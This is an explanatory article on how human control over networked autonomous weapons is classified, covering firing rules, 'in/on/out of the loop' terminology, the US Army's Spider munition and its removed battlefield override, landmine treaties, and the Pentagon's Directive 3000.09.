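# Human control modes in networked autonomous weapons and how autonomy is classified

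## How a weapon is made to fire: operators, sensors and the loop

An autonomous weapon, in the widest sense, is one that attacks a target without a person deciding to attack that particular target. Land mines have worked this way since the nineteenth century. Many newer munitions can be set to either of two modes. In operator-triggered mode, a person sends the command to fire. In sensor-triggered mode, the weapon fires when its sensors detect what someone set them to detect. Networked weapons link the munition by radio or cable to distant sensors and an operator, who may control several munitions at once from well outside the area where they explode.

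Governments, the Red Cross and campaign groups disagree about which of these weapons are autonomous, and about whether a weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can stop its attack. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. The ban's scope would depend on the definition, which could include every mine or only machines that nobody can stop.

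### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is an attack on a particular target, from detection to explosion. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a paper for the think tank CNAS, divides this into about ten tasks, including tracking, cueing, aiming, setting priorities, timing the shot and homing. For most purposes, an engagement can be described in four steps, each of which either a person or a machine can perform.

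| Step | What it involves | Done by a person | Done by a machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Noticing that something is there | A lookout sees dust on a road | A radar return or ground vibration crosses a threshold |
| Identify | Working out what it is | An operator studies a camera image | Software compares the signal with a target profile |
| Select | Settling that this thing is the one to attack | An operator marks one vehicle of three | A program takes the nearest match |
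| Engage | Aiming, firing, guiding and detonating | A gunner aims and pulls a trigger | A missile homes in and a fuse times the explosion |

A target profile is the set of sensor readings that a weapon treats as a target, such as a weight, a heat shape or a radar signal.

Real weapons combine features from different columns. Scharre and Horowitz describe a pilot who attacks an aircraft too far away to see. Radar detects it and a computer proposes an identity. The pilot has no image of the target and decides to attack based on its altitude, its speed, any reply to an electronic friend-or-foe query, and a general sense of the battle. The pilot then launches a missile that homes in on the target. Although the machines do nearly all the work, Scharre and Horowitz count the pilot as having selected the target.

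A pressure mine is harder to fit into the table. Weight on the plate serves as detection, identification and selection all at once, so there is no point between these steps at which a person could intervene. Someone chose where to place the mine and how much weight would set it off, perhaps months earlier. The rival definitions disagree about whether that choice amounts to selecting a target.

### Four firing rules

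Picture a munition beside a road. It has a sensor that responds to heavy vehicles, a radio, and an operator at a control station some distance off. Let S mean that the sensor reports a match with the target profile, O that the operator sends the command to fire, and V that the operator sends a command to hold fire. The munition could follow any of four rules:

- Sensor alone: fire if S.
- Operator alone: fire if O.
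- Approval: fire if S and O.
- Veto: fire if S and no V arrives within a set time, T.

The rules give different results in four simple situations.

| Situation | Sensor alone | Operator alone | Approval | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A vehicle passes and the operator does nothing | Fires | Holds | Holds | Fires |
| A vehicle passes and the operator sends "fire" | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires when T runs out |
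| A vehicle passes and the operator sends "hold" in time | Fires | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| The road is empty and the operator sends "fire" | Holds | Fires | Holds | Holds |

Approval and veto both give the sensor and the operator a part in firing the munition. If the operator does nothing, it fires under veto but not under approval.

Suppose the sensor wrongly classifies a school bus as a target. Under the sensor-alone rule, the munition fires. Under approval, it fires only if the operator also makes a mistake and sends the command. Under veto, it fires unless the operator spots the error and the veto arrives before T runs out. If the operator cannot make out the image and so does nothing, the munition fires under veto but not under approval.

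The length of T matters as much as the rule. If T is shorter than the time a person needs to look and respond, the operator cannot veto in time, and the veto rule becomes the sensor-alone rule with an operator watching. If T is long, an attentive operator can examine every match, but a real target may have driven away by then. Saying that the operator has a veto is therefore not very informative without the value of T in seconds.

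### In, on and out of the loop

Most writers sort weapons by where the human stands in relation to "the loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. Scharre and Horowitz describe three arrangements for machines in general. With a human in the loop, the machine performs its function for a while, then stops and waits for human input. With a human on the loop, the machine continues by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the machine continues by itself and nobody can intervene. Human Rights Watch had used the same three categories for weapons in 2012, and US officials commonly pair them with the classes in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

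A weapon most naturally counts as human-in-the-loop if an operator alone fires it or must approve firing, human-on-the-loop if an operator can veto firing, and human-out-of-the-loop if a sensor alone triggers it. This classification is roughly right, but it is inaccurate in several cases.

The formula "S and O" does not capture the order of events. Some air-to-air missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The pilot fires, the missile flies to a point in space, and its seeker then switches on and looks for something that fits its parameters. Such a missile needs both a human command and a sensor match, so it formally follows the approval rule, but the command comes before the sensor has found anything. Scharre and Horowitz still classify these missiles as human-in-the-loop because pilots use tactics and procedures to make sure that the intended aircraft is the only thing in the seeker's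 view. Their reasoning depends on how crews use the missile, which the formula also leaves out.

The timing of human intervention complicates the "on the loop" category. Scharre and Horowitz count at least 30 countries that have or are developing defences that can shoot down incoming rockets, missiles or aircraft under human supervision. Militaries use the automatic mode because attacks come too fast for a person to approve each shot. Scharre and Horowitz concede that supervisors may be unable to stop a wrong engagement before it happens, though they can shut the system down afterwards. This is a weaker power than the veto rule provides, because it can prevent further wrong engagements but not the first.

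Whether an operator is in or on the loop depends on which process the loop refers to. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), written by a US Army lawyer, gives the example of adaptive cruise control. A driver who sets the system and steers is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead. Armed drones raise the same difficulty. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, Colonel Brandon Baker, the US Air Force's director of remotely piloted aircraft capabilities, wanted to stop having one pilot fly one aircraft and instead put a pilot "on the loop" in charge of a fleet. He added that a human would still decide on airstrikes. Under the four rules, that pilot would be on the loop for flying and in the loop for firing.

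DiNapoli would drop the "loop" vocabulary altogether, partly because it is unclear which loop is meant and partly because the vocabulary sets no threshold for how much a person must know or do to count as "in" it. The second objection seems stronger. Naming the step resolves the ambiguity, and Scharre and Horowitz themselves insist that calling a machine autonomous is meaningless without specifying the task. But naming the step does not establish whether an operator who presses "approve" in half a second has decided anything.

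### Where the loop came from

The phrase "human in the loop" is older than the debate about autonomous weapons. DiNapoli traces it to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, in which M. J. Pedelty divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. The loop was an engineer's feedback loop, in which a sensor takes a measurement, a controller compares it with the desired value, an actuator makes a correction, and the sensor measures again.

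Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, divided autonomy into degrees. The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely controlled vehicles and mechanical arms for underwater work. The report focuses on "supervisory control", in which a machine with its own sensors and computer acts by itself for short periods, under restricted conditions, while a person monitors it from a distance and steps in from time to time. For example, the operator of an experimental arm at MIT in those years could store a routine for taking a nut off a bolt, start it with one button, and interrupt it by pulling a control stick or pressing "stop".

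Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels of automation, from level 1, where the human does the whole job, to level 10, where the computer decides whether to do it and whether to tell anyone. Levels 5 and 6 correspond to two of the firing rules, approval and veto. At level 5 the computer selects an action and "implements it if human approves". At level 6 it selects an action and "informs human in plenty of time to stop it". Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens relaxed this time requirement when they restated the list in 2000, giving the human only "a restricted time to veto" at level 6.

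The 2000 version also split the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. These roughly match detect, identify, select and engage, and a system can have a different level of automation at each stage. An air defence battery might have highly automated detection and identification but still need approval to fire. Even the model's proponents called it a gross oversimplification, since the stages overlap in time. Other writers have produced their own scales, which rarely agree with one another, and in 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, abandoned levels of autonomy.

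Marra and McNeil (2013), in *Understanding "the Loop"*, propose a different origin for the phrase. They write that when people argue about humans in, on or out of the loop, they are referring to the cycle of observe, orient, decide and act described by the US Air Force pilot and strategist John Boyd. Boyd held that the fighter pilot who completes the cycle faster and more accurately wins. It seems doubtful that the phrase began with Boyd, because Pedelty was using it in 1965 and Boyd developed the cycle in the 1970s, but the proposal is more persuasive as an account of what officers have in mind.

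The US Air Force's 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft combined Boyd's cycle with supervisory control. It aimed to compress the cycle, and it put "man on the loop" in brackets after "supervisory control". Marra and McNeil quote its forecast that humans would increasingly be "'on the loop'—monitoring the execution of certain decisions". Researchers also brought the idea of supervisory control into work on military systems. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, by Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, applied the 2000 model to US Army operators supervising numerous robotic air and ground vehicles. Sharkey's *Staying in the loop* (2016) referred to the "human supervisory control of weapons".

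By then officials were using the terms to state policy. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the US command that defends North America, told senators in 2020 that the military had to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop to act "at the speed of relevance". In 2024 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Craig Martell, doubted that a human in the loop for every autonomous decision was still possible. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that officials and commentators often say US policy requires a human in the loop, but that the directive contains no such requirement.

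Mistakes became harder to reverse when this kind of control moved from undersea manipulators to weapons. An undersea operator could usually stop the arm, check its work and start again. An explosion cannot be undone, so the same power to intervene may come too late with a munition.

### What a network adds

The imagined munition has so far been one object with one sensor. Scharre and Horowitz prefer the term "weapon system", which covers the munition, launcher, sensors, targeting process and communications links, possibly spread over several vehicles or sites. A networked version of the roadside munition might have a sensor two hundred metres up the road, a relay on a hill, and a control station where one operator looks after a dozen munitions.

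Operator-triggered and sensor-triggered fire are harder to tell apart when the sensor is separate from the munition. A munition with no sensor of its own fires when it receives a coded signal. The fire is operator-triggered if a person pressed a button to send that signal, and sensor-triggered if software at the control station sent it because the distant sensor reported a match. The munition is identical in both cases, so inspecting it alone cannot show which mode is in use.

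Distance and the number of alarms also affect whether a veto arrives in time. The alarm has to reach the station, the operator has to judge it, and the veto has to travel back. If the signal takes d seconds each way and the operator needs r seconds, a veto works only when 2d + r is less than T, the time before the munition fires. If n alarms arrive together and one person takes them in turn, the last veto needs 2d + nr seconds. If d is 1 second, r is 8 and T is 30, the operator can deal with three alarms in 26 seconds, but a fourth would take 34, so that munition fires before anyone has judged its target. Under an approval rule it would wait, perhaps until its target had gone.

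Links also fail when hills block them, enemies jam them or equipment breaks. The munition receives no input whether the link is dead or the operator is silent, so the designers have to decide beforehand what it will do in that case.

### Four ways to stop a weapon

People use "override", "abort", "deactivate" and "self-destruct" loosely, sometimes as if they were the same safeguard.

An override is the operator's power to countermand the weapon. It can be a veto, as in the imagined munition, where a person forbids the system to fire when it is about to do so, or a switch on the equipment itself. Crews of ship and base defences work beside their systems, and Scharre and Horowitz note that they can therefore intervene at the hardware if the software malfunctions or someone hacks it. The operator of a remote munition can intervene only through the communications link.

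An abort function stops an attack already under way. It matters most for weapons with long flight times. A cruise missile may fly for hours, and operators can retarget the Block IV version of the US Tomahawk in flight through a communications link. A "fire and forget" missile has no such link, so nobody can recall it after launch. A munition that explodes where it lies leaves very little time to abort, because the blast may come a fraction of a second after the trigger.

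A deactivated munition stays in place but cannot fire. An operator may deactivate it by command, for instance to let friendly troops through, and may be able to reactivate it later. Deactivation can also happen without an operator. The term "self-deactivating" in the mine protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, refers to munitions that permanently stop working when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out.

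Self-destruction blows up the munition, usually on a timer. This protects people who use the road later by limiting how long the danger lasts, but the timer does not depend on what is on the road while the munition is active. A munition that follows the sensor-alone rule and destroys itself after four hours is still a sensor-alone munition for those four hours, so self-destruction is not evidence of human control over an attack.

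### The machine, the setting or the person

Suppose an army buys the roadside munition with a switch that selects among all four rules, and keeps the switch set to approval. Is the munition an autonomous weapon?

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can carry out an entire mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision on each attack, which puts that person in the loop. The Congressional Research Service says the US definitions rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is, though other definitions use different criteria.

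If weapons are classified by what the machine can do, the roadside munition is autonomous even in storage, because it can fire on the sensor alone. If they are classified by their current setting, a soldier changes the class by turning the switch, perhaps several times in a night. If they are classified by the operator's role, one must find out what the operator knew and chose, and how many seconds they had to choose, as well as the weapon's design and switch setting.

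## The Spider munition: one design, two ways of firing

The US Army's XM7 Spider is a real weapon much like the roadside munition with a switch. It is a field of small grenade launchers that one soldier controls from a laptop, and it was designed with two settings. In the standard setting, the grenades fire only when the soldier sends the command. The other setting, called the "battlefield override", lets a touch on a tripwire fire them without a command from the soldier. The Army removed the override in 2008, the year before it first sent Spider to Afghanistan.

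### What counts as a mine

A soldier was put in control partly for legal reasons. The Ottawa Convention of 1997, also called the Mine Ban Treaty, forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. It defines these as mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person" that will incapacitate, injure or kill. Because the definition depends on what sets the weapon off, a munition that explodes only on a soldier's command falls outside it, even if it sits in the same place as a mine and does the same damage.

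The Claymore is a charge that sprays fragments in one direction. According to Human Rights Watch's *Development and Production of New Landmines*, part of a 2005 briefing paper, the convention permits a Claymore that a soldier fires by command but prohibits one that a victim sets off, usually through a tripwire.

The United States has never joined the Ottawa Convention. Landmine Monitor's *United States*, a 2013 country profile, notes that the country does belong to Amended Protocol II of the CCW. That protocol regulates anti-personnel mines without banning them, and it defines them as mines "primarily" designed to explode when a person comes near or touches them. The Ottawa Convention's definition does not include the word "primarily". A government could therefore argue that a munition which soldiers normally fire by command, with a tripwire setting in reserve, is not an anti-personnel mine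 under the protocol.

The protocol also has a separate class of "other devices", which includes munitions that soldiers place by hand and set off by remote control, such as Spider in its standard setting. Some duties, such as taking feasible precautions to protect civilians, apply to both classes, but anti-personnel mines are subject to further conditions. Soldiers who lay them by hand must either keep them inside a fenced and monitored area or use mines that become harmless on their own. No more than one in ten of those mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. The treaty law that bound the United States therefore did not prohibit either of Spider's settings.

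### From tripwire to grenade

The Army began looking for a replacement for its long-lived mines in November 1997, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's 2008 audit, *Spider XM-7 Network Command Munition*. President Clinton's 1998 policy aimed to end the use of anti-personnel mines outside Korea by 2003 and to field an alternative for Korea by 2006. Alliant Techsystems and Textron developed Spider together.

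A full field has up to 63 munition control units with six launchers each, so one operator may be responsible for 378 grenades. In 2005, Human Rights Watch cited 2004 Army budget papers for a figure of 84 munitions, but Pentagon testers reported 63 units from 2005 to 2019.

Soldiers place the units by hand. On the operator's command, each unit deploys tripwires across the sectors its launchers cover. When someone touches a wire, the unit sends an encrypted radio signal to the control station, a rugged laptop with a touchscreen. Defense Industry Daily's *Along Came A Spider* puts the radio range at about 1.5 kilometres, or about 4 kilometres with a repeater.

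Defense Update's *Spider Unattended Ground Sensor* describes an operator who weighs the signal together with direct observation of the field and guidance from the chain of command. No grenade fires unless the operator acts. The operator can fire the grenades that cover the touched wire, or wait for more intruders to come within range and fire several grenades at once. Some loads are non-lethal.

A child and a soldier can trigger the same tripwire signal, so someone has to see the intruder, and the operator may be too far away to do so. Human Rights Watch's *US New Landmines Iraq Raise Fears Civilian Risk* (2005) had raised this problem about Matrix, a forerunner of Spider that let soldiers in Iraq fire Claymores from a laptop. In it, Steve Goose, who ran the organisation's arms division, called "a faraway blip on a laptop screen" a poor way to tell a combatant from a civilian. The Army's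 programme manager replied that Matrix had no tripwires and relied on electro-optical and infrared sensors and on visual identification.

Spider's operator relied on a second soldier, the observer, to do much of the watching. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which reports every year on how new weapons perform in soldiers' hands, concluded this after a 2010 test. According to DOT&E's *Spider*, the entry for that fiscal year, the system's effectiveness depended on communication between operator and observer, clear rules of engagement and training. Units had to practise setting up an observation post and keeping in radio contact with it. In practice, human control involved at least two people, and the operator might fire based on the observer's description.

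### The battlefield override

The override kept the tripwires but changed what happened after someone touched one. In a 2001 report to Congress, quoted by Human Rights Watch, the Pentagon described it as a software feature called "target activation". According to the same report, the Joint Chiefs of Staff judged that a system without it would be inadequate in tactical conditions and against electronic countermeasures. For example, a field that only an operator can fire would not work if an enemy jammed the radio link.

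In 2004, an Army magazine described a broader use for the setting. The American Prospect's *Along Came Spider* (2006) quotes its explanation that the operator can put the field in "an autonomous mode" when soldiers already know of or expect an enemy. Each munition then detects, reports and engages immediately. The Army magazine did not say who would decide that an enemy was expected, or by what criteria.

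In this mode, the sensor alone triggered the munition, and the operator had no time to veto. The Pentagon wrote in December 2004 that the operator could "regain control of the munitions at any time", but doing so could only prevent later explosions. It also required a working radio link, and the Joint Chiefs wanted the mode partly because that link could be lost.

Pentagon documents regularly described this setting as autonomous. But an essay in War on the Rocks argues that a tripwire mine has no autonomy in its critical functions, because it is only off or on and does not select targets.

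### Why the Army gave it up

Critics objected to the override more than to Spider as a whole. Human Rights Watch's *US Pentagon Poised Resume Production Antipersonnel Mines* (2005) asked Congress and the Pentagon to make further funding conditional on removing the override. Its *US Senators Move Stop Landmine Production* (2006) argued that the override made Spider an anti-personnel mine that the Ottawa Convention would prohibit. On this view, a weapon that could be set to fire when its victim touched it was a mine, whichever setting soldiers normally used. Scott Stedjan of the US Campaign to Ban Landmines told The American Prospect that the government had produced "another conventional landmine with a switch".

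Komp (2006), in *Landmine Abolitionists Balk at Pentagon's Pursuit of 'Alternatives'*, reports that Richard Kidd, who headed the State Department's office for weapons removal, defended Spider in a letter. Kidd wrote that Spider did not add to the global landmine problem, because the munitions would destroy or deactivate themselves after a set period. His argument is a good answer to the complaint that mines kill people decades after a war, but it does not address the complaint about the override, which concerned who could set the munitions off.

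Congress took up the second complaint. Its December 2005 defence spending bill required the Secretary of the Army to study the possible indiscriminate effects of new mine technologies before any decision to produce them. Human Rights Watch says the override prompted this requirement. The Army nevertheless signed a $31 million contract for low-rate production on 30 June 2006, and in August Congress had still not received the study.

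That month Senators Patrick Leahy and Arlen Specter introduced a bill against buying any weapon "designed to be victim-activated". Their speeches in the Congressional Record (2006) praise the Pentagon's work on operator-controlled munitions but do not name Spider. Specter argued that a person in the loop "can distinguish between an enemy combatant and a civilian". Leahy's office told The American Prospect that the override was "completely inconsistent" with the purpose of the Pentagon's work. The bill never became law.

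Descriptions of Spider usually link it to the landmine policy that President Bush announced in February 2004. That policy ended the use of "persistent" mines, those that stay live indefinitely, after 2010, and called for alternatives that destroy or deactivate themselves. It limited how long a mine could remain dangerous but did not require an operator to fire it. DOT&E's *Spider XM7 Network Command Munition*, the entry for fiscal 2006, is good evidence of this, because it describes Spider as satisfying the 2004 policy and also says that the operator could direct the munitions "to act autonomously in response to intruders". A year later DOT&E added the words "if authorized".

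In May 2008 the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, the senior officers who approve what a weapon must be able to do, revised Spider's casualty requirement to a level that the munition could reach with an operator alone. In July the Army announced that it would field Spider without the override. The Inspector General's auditors had not described the change in their draft, and they revised the draft after the project manager objected.

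The official explanations for removing the override differ. The Inspector General reports that the Army had found it "not required" for protecting its forces. DOT&E's fiscal 2008 entry attributes the removal to "congressional interest and FY08 budget actions", without specifying the actions. DOT&E's explanation seems more convincing. The Joint Chiefs had told Congress that Spider would be inadequate without the override, and the Army had to revise the casualty requirement after the removal. The Army then awarded a two-year contract to find ways to "mitigate the loss", which it would probably not have done if it had no need of the override.

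### Could soldiers run the field?

DOT&E's annual entries give a fairly full account of Spider's performance. The US fiscal year begins in October, so some tests are listed under the following year.

| Test | Version | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| September 2005, Missouri | Original design, with override | Hardware and software needed changes |
| March–April 2007, Texas | Original design, with override | Too complex; heavy demand for batteries; jamming affected control |
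| February–March 2009, North Carolina | Operator only | Complex and hard to sustain; units less able to control the field |
| May 2010, Missouri | Operator only | 15 of 16 missions succeeded, but many control units failed early |
| October–November 2012 | Operator only, revised | Effective and suitable for use |
| May 2016, Texas | Increment 1A, with new control unit | 13 of 20 missions without an essential failure |
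| October 2018, Kentucky | Increment 1A | Contributed to the response to 60% of intrusions; 59% of missions without an essential failure |

Spider's complexity was a problem before the Army removed the override. DOT&E asked for modifications after the 2005 test. After further trials in Alaska in early 2006, the main operational test was delayed because of reliability and complexity problems. In that test, held in 2007, soldiers struggled with the software, the equipment and the electronic manuals. Jamming also interfered with their control of the munitions, which partly supported the Joint Chiefs' worry. By October 2008 the programme manager had confirmed that Spider could operate alongside the Army's own jammers.

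The 2009 test was the first of the operator-only version. DOT&E concluded that the loss of autonomous firing, together with the complexity of the hardware and software, reduced a unit's ability "to control and fight a munition field". This is the most direct official evidence that requiring an operator made the system less effective militarily. The size of the effect is hard to judge because DOT&E did not separate the two causes or report a side-by-side trial of the settings. Meanwhile, the Army was sending three brigades in Afghanistan 66 partial systems, which had full control equipment but fewer munitions.

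In May 2010 the operators did much better. Soldiers set up the field on time, maintained it and achieved lethal effects against simulated enemies in 15 of 16 missions. But the equipment was unreliable. The Army wanted to reuse each control unit up to seven times before repair, and only 9 of 30 met that standard. Spider units "sterilise", or permanently stop working, if someone tampers with them. Of 43 new units, 22 sterilised without any tampering, which DOT&E attributed to the complexity of the software and safety features.

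Operators also had to do much more than decide when to fire. A platoon running 20 control units for 60 hours could use 86 disposable batteries, costing $2,400. DOT&E called Spider skills "perishable", meaning soldiers lost them without regular practice. According to DOT&E, a user test in June 2011 showed that new software and better training made the units more likely to meet the reuse standard. In February 2012, DOT&E still judged the system poorly suited to field use and noted that soldiers needed extensive initial training and more later.

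Based on the test in late 2012, DOT&E reported that the Army had corrected the two main deficiencies. A trained unit could use Spider as part of a protective obstacle and achieve the effects its commander wanted. This is good evidence that, after about seven years of testing and redesign, people could run the field roughly as the designers intended.

The system became less reliable after the Army replaced its control unit. The upgraded version, Increment 1A, had to have a 96% chance of completing a 72-hour mission without an essential failure. In the 2016 test that DOT&E describes, its computer completed 13 of 20 missions (65%). If failures were independent, a system that met the standard would do that badly in fewer than one in 100,000 such tests. In June 2018 the Army lowered the requirement to 91%. DOT&E put reliability in development testing at 81% and reported that the Army had made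 no software changes that year to address the problems, relying mostly on new procedures and manuals.

The upgraded system had its main operational test that October, with an engineer platoon attached to an infantry company. DOT&E judged it neither effective nor suitable. It contributed to the unit's response in 60% of intrusions, a lower share than the original Spider did in 2012. Soldiers found it hard to use, and their leaders did not trust it. The Army required the control unit to run for 30 days, but in earlier development testing it slowed down so much after 15 days of continuous use that an operator could no longer respond effectively to intruders.

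These failures matter more in an operator-only weapon. When the control station stops working, nobody can fire the grenades, and the soldiers behind the field lose part of their protection. A civilian who wanders in is safer, however, because the same breakdown with the override on would leave the tripwires live, and the operator could not switch them off. C4ISRNET's *New Spider munition upgrades keep humans in the loop* (2018) took Spider as evidence that armies can keep a person in control of such weapons, but only with much more labour than an automatic system needs.

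DOT&E's published results cover missions, batteries, breakdowns and casualties among simulated enemies. They don't give the rate at which operators mistook civilians for combatants, the figure that would matter most for Specter's argument. The tests are therefore much stronger evidence that soldiers could fire Spider by command than that they could tell whom they were firing at.

### Does Spider destroy itself?

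Official and press accounts disagree about what happens to a Spider that soldiers leave behind. The US Army's *Spider*, an entry in its 2012 weapons handbook, lists a "self-destruct capability", while Defense Industry Daily describes units that only deactivate. The programme that produced Spider had a confusing name, the "Non-Self-Destruct Alternative", which refers to the mines Spider was to replace, because those mines did not destroy themselves.

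The accounts are consistent if they describe different mechanisms. According to the Inspector General, Spider "can also be ordered to self-destruct", so an operator with a working link can blow up the munitions. Without that command, the battery eventually runs out. Defense Industry Daily says that it lasts at least 30 days and that the designers deliberately made the unit stop working when the battery dies. Sterilisation after tampering also leaves a unit inert. An inert unit cannot fire, but it still contains whatever explosives its launchers held, so it is less safe than one that has destroyed itself or that soldiers have collected.

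Komp's article first said only soldiers could make a Spider safe once it was in override. A correction, made after discussions with Human Rights Watch and the Pentagon, said the automatic safeguard also appeared to work in override, after some period.

### Weapons against vehicles

The Ottawa Convention covers only mines that a person sets off, so its members may still use mines that respond to vehicles. Human Rights Watch reports that the American Volcano system originally combined anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines, and that the United States made 191,000 mines for a version with only anti-vehicle mines between 1996 and 2004. Britain, a member of the convention, brought that version into service in 2001.

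Spider's closest relative is the XM1100 Scorpion, a networked anti-tank munition from the Intelligent Munitions System programme. The Pentagon planned for soldiers to control the system "in either an autonomous mode or via Man-in-the-Loop control". The convention would have allowed the autonomous mode against vehicles, but by 2013 both Spider and Scorpion were solely command-detonated, according to Landmine Monitor, the research arm of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The early plans for the Intelligent Munitions System included anti-personnel effects, and in 2002 a congressional conference report had directed the Army to make sure its next "intelligent minefield" complied with the convention. Either fact may explain why the Army dropped Scorpion's autonomous mode.

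Spider acquired an anti-vehicle role. The US Army's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2012) describes it as a remotely controlled system with both anti-vehicle and anti-personnel effects. In the 2016 test, soldiers used Increment 1A to create anti-vehicle obstacles.

The Army kept sensor triggers on its ordinary anti-vehicle mines. A later Landmine Monitor profile describes plans to modernise Volcano, which scatters mines from trucks and helicopters, and to field a networked "Gator Landmine Replacement" from 2023 that would use non-lethal means to keep civilians away. Both reportedly comply with the convention. A weapon that only a vehicle can set off does not need an operator to comply. The Army still described the operator as essential for anti-personnel munitions. In *US Army tests Spider 1A (video)* (Gourley, 2016), the Gator replacement's product manager, Lieutenant Colonel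 O'Neal Williams, explained that a person "has to actually press the button to detonate it".

### US policy and the withdrawals from the convention

American policy on anti-personnel mines has changed repeatedly since Spider entered service. In 2020 the first Trump administration allowed the armed forces to develop, acquire and use them anywhere, and gave commanders the authority to deploy them, according to FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group. President Biden reversed this in June 2022, banning American use almost everywhere and aiming to eventually join the Ottawa Convention. FCNL's *Understanding Landmines* again counts the United States among 12 countries that develop, produce or acquire anti-personnel mines, following a policy shift under the second Trump administration.

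The legal reason for having an operator influenced American aid to Ukraine, which had joined the convention, but only for a time. Under the 2022 policy, a US official stressed that the munitions going to Ukraine were "command-detonated with a person in the loop", which Landmine Monitor notes is lawful for a member. According to Counter-IED Report's *Human Rights Watch Q&A*, the Biden administration announced on 20 November 2024 that it would send Ukraine anti-personnel mines after all, and announced a second transfer on 2 December.

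Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the convention. It requires six months' notice, so the three Baltic states left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) disputes the military case for going back to mines. *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare* (ICRC, 2025) argues that precision-guided weapons can now deny ground to an enemy, and that soldiers can redirect them as conditions change, which they cannot do with victim-activated mines. Spider's test record suggests that replacing mines is not always simple, though Spider is a networked minefield and not the kind of precision weapon the ICRC means.

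For countries still in the convention, the legal reason for giving Spider an operator is as strong as it was in 1997. The convention never bound the United States, where pressure from Congress and the hope of joining later did more to keep a person in control. The five countries that left remain parties to Amended Protocol II, so they could now lawfully field a Spider with its override if they fenced and monitored the area or met the limits on how long the munitions stay live. Those conditions don't require a person to approve the shot.

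## The US view: who selects the target decides the class

The Pentagon classifies a weapon by whether an operator selected its target. The rule comes from Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed that November. Kathleen Hicks later held the same post and approved a revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is internal policy for the US armed forces and defence agencies, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

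The directive covers lethal and non-lethal weapons, including guided munitions that select targets automatically. It does not apply to mines, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or munitions that an operator steers to the target, for instance by wire. Spider is hard to classify because the directive excludes mines. The Army had given up the battlefield override four years before the first version of the directive. A similar munition today would fall under the directive only if the Pentagon decided it was not a mine, and the directive does not define "mine".

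### Two classes and a subclass

The 2023 text defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without ..." It defines a semi-autonomous weapon system as one "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

Selection is the only one of the four steps of an engagement (detect, identify, select and engage) that determines a weapon's class. In a semi-autonomous weapon, the operator must select the targets, but almost everything else can be automatic. The machine may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in on the target.

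An operator can select several targets at once if they form a "specific target group". The directive defines this as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla, and excludes general classes and types of target, such as one model of tank. An operator who picks out six tanks on a road has therefore selected all six, and a missile that chooses among them is still semi-autonomous. Sending a weapon to attack any tank of a given model does not count as selecting a target under the directive. The classification is less clear if the six tanks scatter.

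The directive has a third term, the operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, which gives operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements". Supervised systems are a subclass of autonomous weapons. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system expressly includes them, because an operator can override them but they "can select and engage targets without further operator input after activation". This is consistent with the rest of the directive, since a weapon that fires unless someone stops it has selected the target itself, and the operator can only stop the engagement. Commentators often treat supervised systems as a middle category, which the text does not support. Just Security lists them as one of three levels of autonomy, and the Congressional Research Service writes that the directive "contrasts" them with autonomous systems.

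The directive's requirement for the override is fairly weak: it must let operators step in "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which allows some damage and doesn't specify a time in seconds.

Leaving aside the exclusion of mines, the imagined roadside munition would be semi-autonomous if the operator fires it or approves each shot. It would be autonomous under both the veto rule and the sensor-alone rule, but operator-supervised only under the veto rule. If the veto period were too short for anyone to react, the munition would still be autonomous but would hardly qualify as supervised.

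### What the 2023 revision changed

*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), a Pentagon news service article reproduced by ASDNews, reported that "the core of the directive remains unchanged". It attributed the update to advances in technology, changes in the department's structure and a different security environment. The basic classes did stay the same, but several changes affect which weapons get extra scrutiny.

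| Point | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The person using the weapon | "Human operator" | "Operator" |
| "Specific target group" | No definition | A discrete group; a type or general class does not count |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time and geographic area |
| Supervised defences that skip senior review | Those of crewed installations and vehicles | Also those of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and networked defences located away from the base |
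| What those defences may select | Anything except humans | Materiel |
| Weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes | No explicit rule | Need senior review unless an exemption applies |
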